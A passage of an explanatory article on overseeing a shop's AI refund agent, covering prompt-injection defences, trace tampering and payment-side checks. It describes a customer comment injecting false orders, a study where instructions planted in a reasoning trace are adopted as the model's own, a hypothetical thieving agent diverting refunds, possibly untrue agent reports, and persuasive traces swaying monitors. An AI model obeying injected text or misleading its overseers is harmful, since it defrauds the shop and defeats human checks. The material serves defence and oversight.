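| The new layout flips 5 of the 92. | The agent's verdict on these claims is unstable. | The payments were wrong, or the layout caused every flip. |
| The other 87 stay approved. | These approvals survived two checks. | They were soundly formed or truthfully reported. |

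Some of the 5 flips may be due to chance. The shop can estimate how many by running the same 92 claims again unchanged. If 2 flip anyway, the layout probably accounts for only about 3 of the 5. The sample is also small, so although 5.4% of these claims flipped, the rate for similar claims in future could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

The shop may still pay these 5 claims once someone has checked the stated reasons against the rule.

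All 87 remaining approvals could have come from the stock phrase, because moving the receipt doesn't remove the word that triggers it. To find out, the shop could rerun the 87 claims with goods from the sale. It would also have to delete the customer's history from some of the claims to check whether the agent's reports were true.

### Keeping outside text from giving orders

Sometimes the wrong influence comes from outside. A customer might write in the comments on her claim that head office has already approved it and that the agent must pay. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that it can work because an agent's input mixes instructions with data, and current models can't reliably separate them.

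Developers can label which text is instructions and which is data, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these labels don't create a firm boundary. A design called StruQ goes further by putting instructions and data in separate channels and training the model to obey only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes this as strong in concept but notes that it requires retraining, which may be difficult for a company that uses someone else's closed model.

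Other designs restrict the agent from outside. In one pattern from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. If the plan is to read a calendar and email the user's boss, text planted in the calendar can't add a step or call another tool, but it can still change what the email says. Similarly, a comment couldn't make a refund agent with a fixed plan export the customer database, but it could still sway whether the agent pays or refuses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several more designs, including FIDES, which controls information flow, and Progent, which controls an agent's privileges. It also cites work from 2025 in which attackers got past existing defences by adapting to them.

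Researchers consider the problem unsolved. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), separating instructions from data would prevent many injections but probably not all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists this separation as an open research problem and raises the question of whether it is attainable. Separation is difficult partly because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a web page's directions for using a piece of software.

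These designs address security rather than deviance, and an agent can have a problem with either one alone. An agent that believes the comment about head office may be weighing it as a reason, in which case the agent is gullible but its decision is properly formed. An agent that no outsider could manipulate might still have the stock phrase, since the receipt that triggers it is data the agent is supposed to read.

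### Protecting the trace

Text planted in the trace can be especially hard for a model to recognize as foreign. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues placed the same instruction to leave out Abraham Lincoln in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed the wish to the user. When it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the model referred to "the assistant's think section". The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln", as if the decision were its own, only when the instruction was in the trace.

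An operator can keep traces on its own servers, reject any trace text that arrives from users or tools, and sign each trace cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. Ordinary software should check the signatures because an agent may skip the check, like the one in the Hugging Face attack that ran a script without verifying who had sent it. Hao and colleagues did not test any of these protections. The protections would keep outsiders from writing in the trace directly, but the agent could still copy a customer's comment into its reasoning, and it would still write its own stock phrase.

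### Checking the payment itself

The shop can also check a payment without examining how the agent decided on it. A few lines of ordinary code can look up the item and block refunds on sale goods. This stops the coat refund whether the agent has a stock phrase, a bad aim or a mistaken belief about the rule. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends policy checks outside the model, along with isolation and limited privileges. For example, the shop could allow refunds only to the card the customer paid with, so the thieving agent couldn't send money to its favoured account.

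For large refunds, the shop can require a person's approval. The reviewer should compare the claim with the rule before reading the trace, since a persuasive trace could sway her as it swayed Howe and Carroll's small monitor. The main drawback is the time this takes, and she may stop looking closely after hundreds of correct approvals.

The case for these checks comes from security research on whether they block forbidden actions, not on whether they reveal deviant decisions. They can stop the refund for the coat without revealing that the decision was deviant. But code can enforce only written rules, and the shop probably uses an agent because some questions are hard to reduce to rules, such as whether a customer has worn a coat or only tried it on. For those questions, a cap on the refund amount can limit the damage from a bad verdict, but the shop still depends on the agent's judgement.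 Somebody also has to update the code whenever the shop changes its refund rule.
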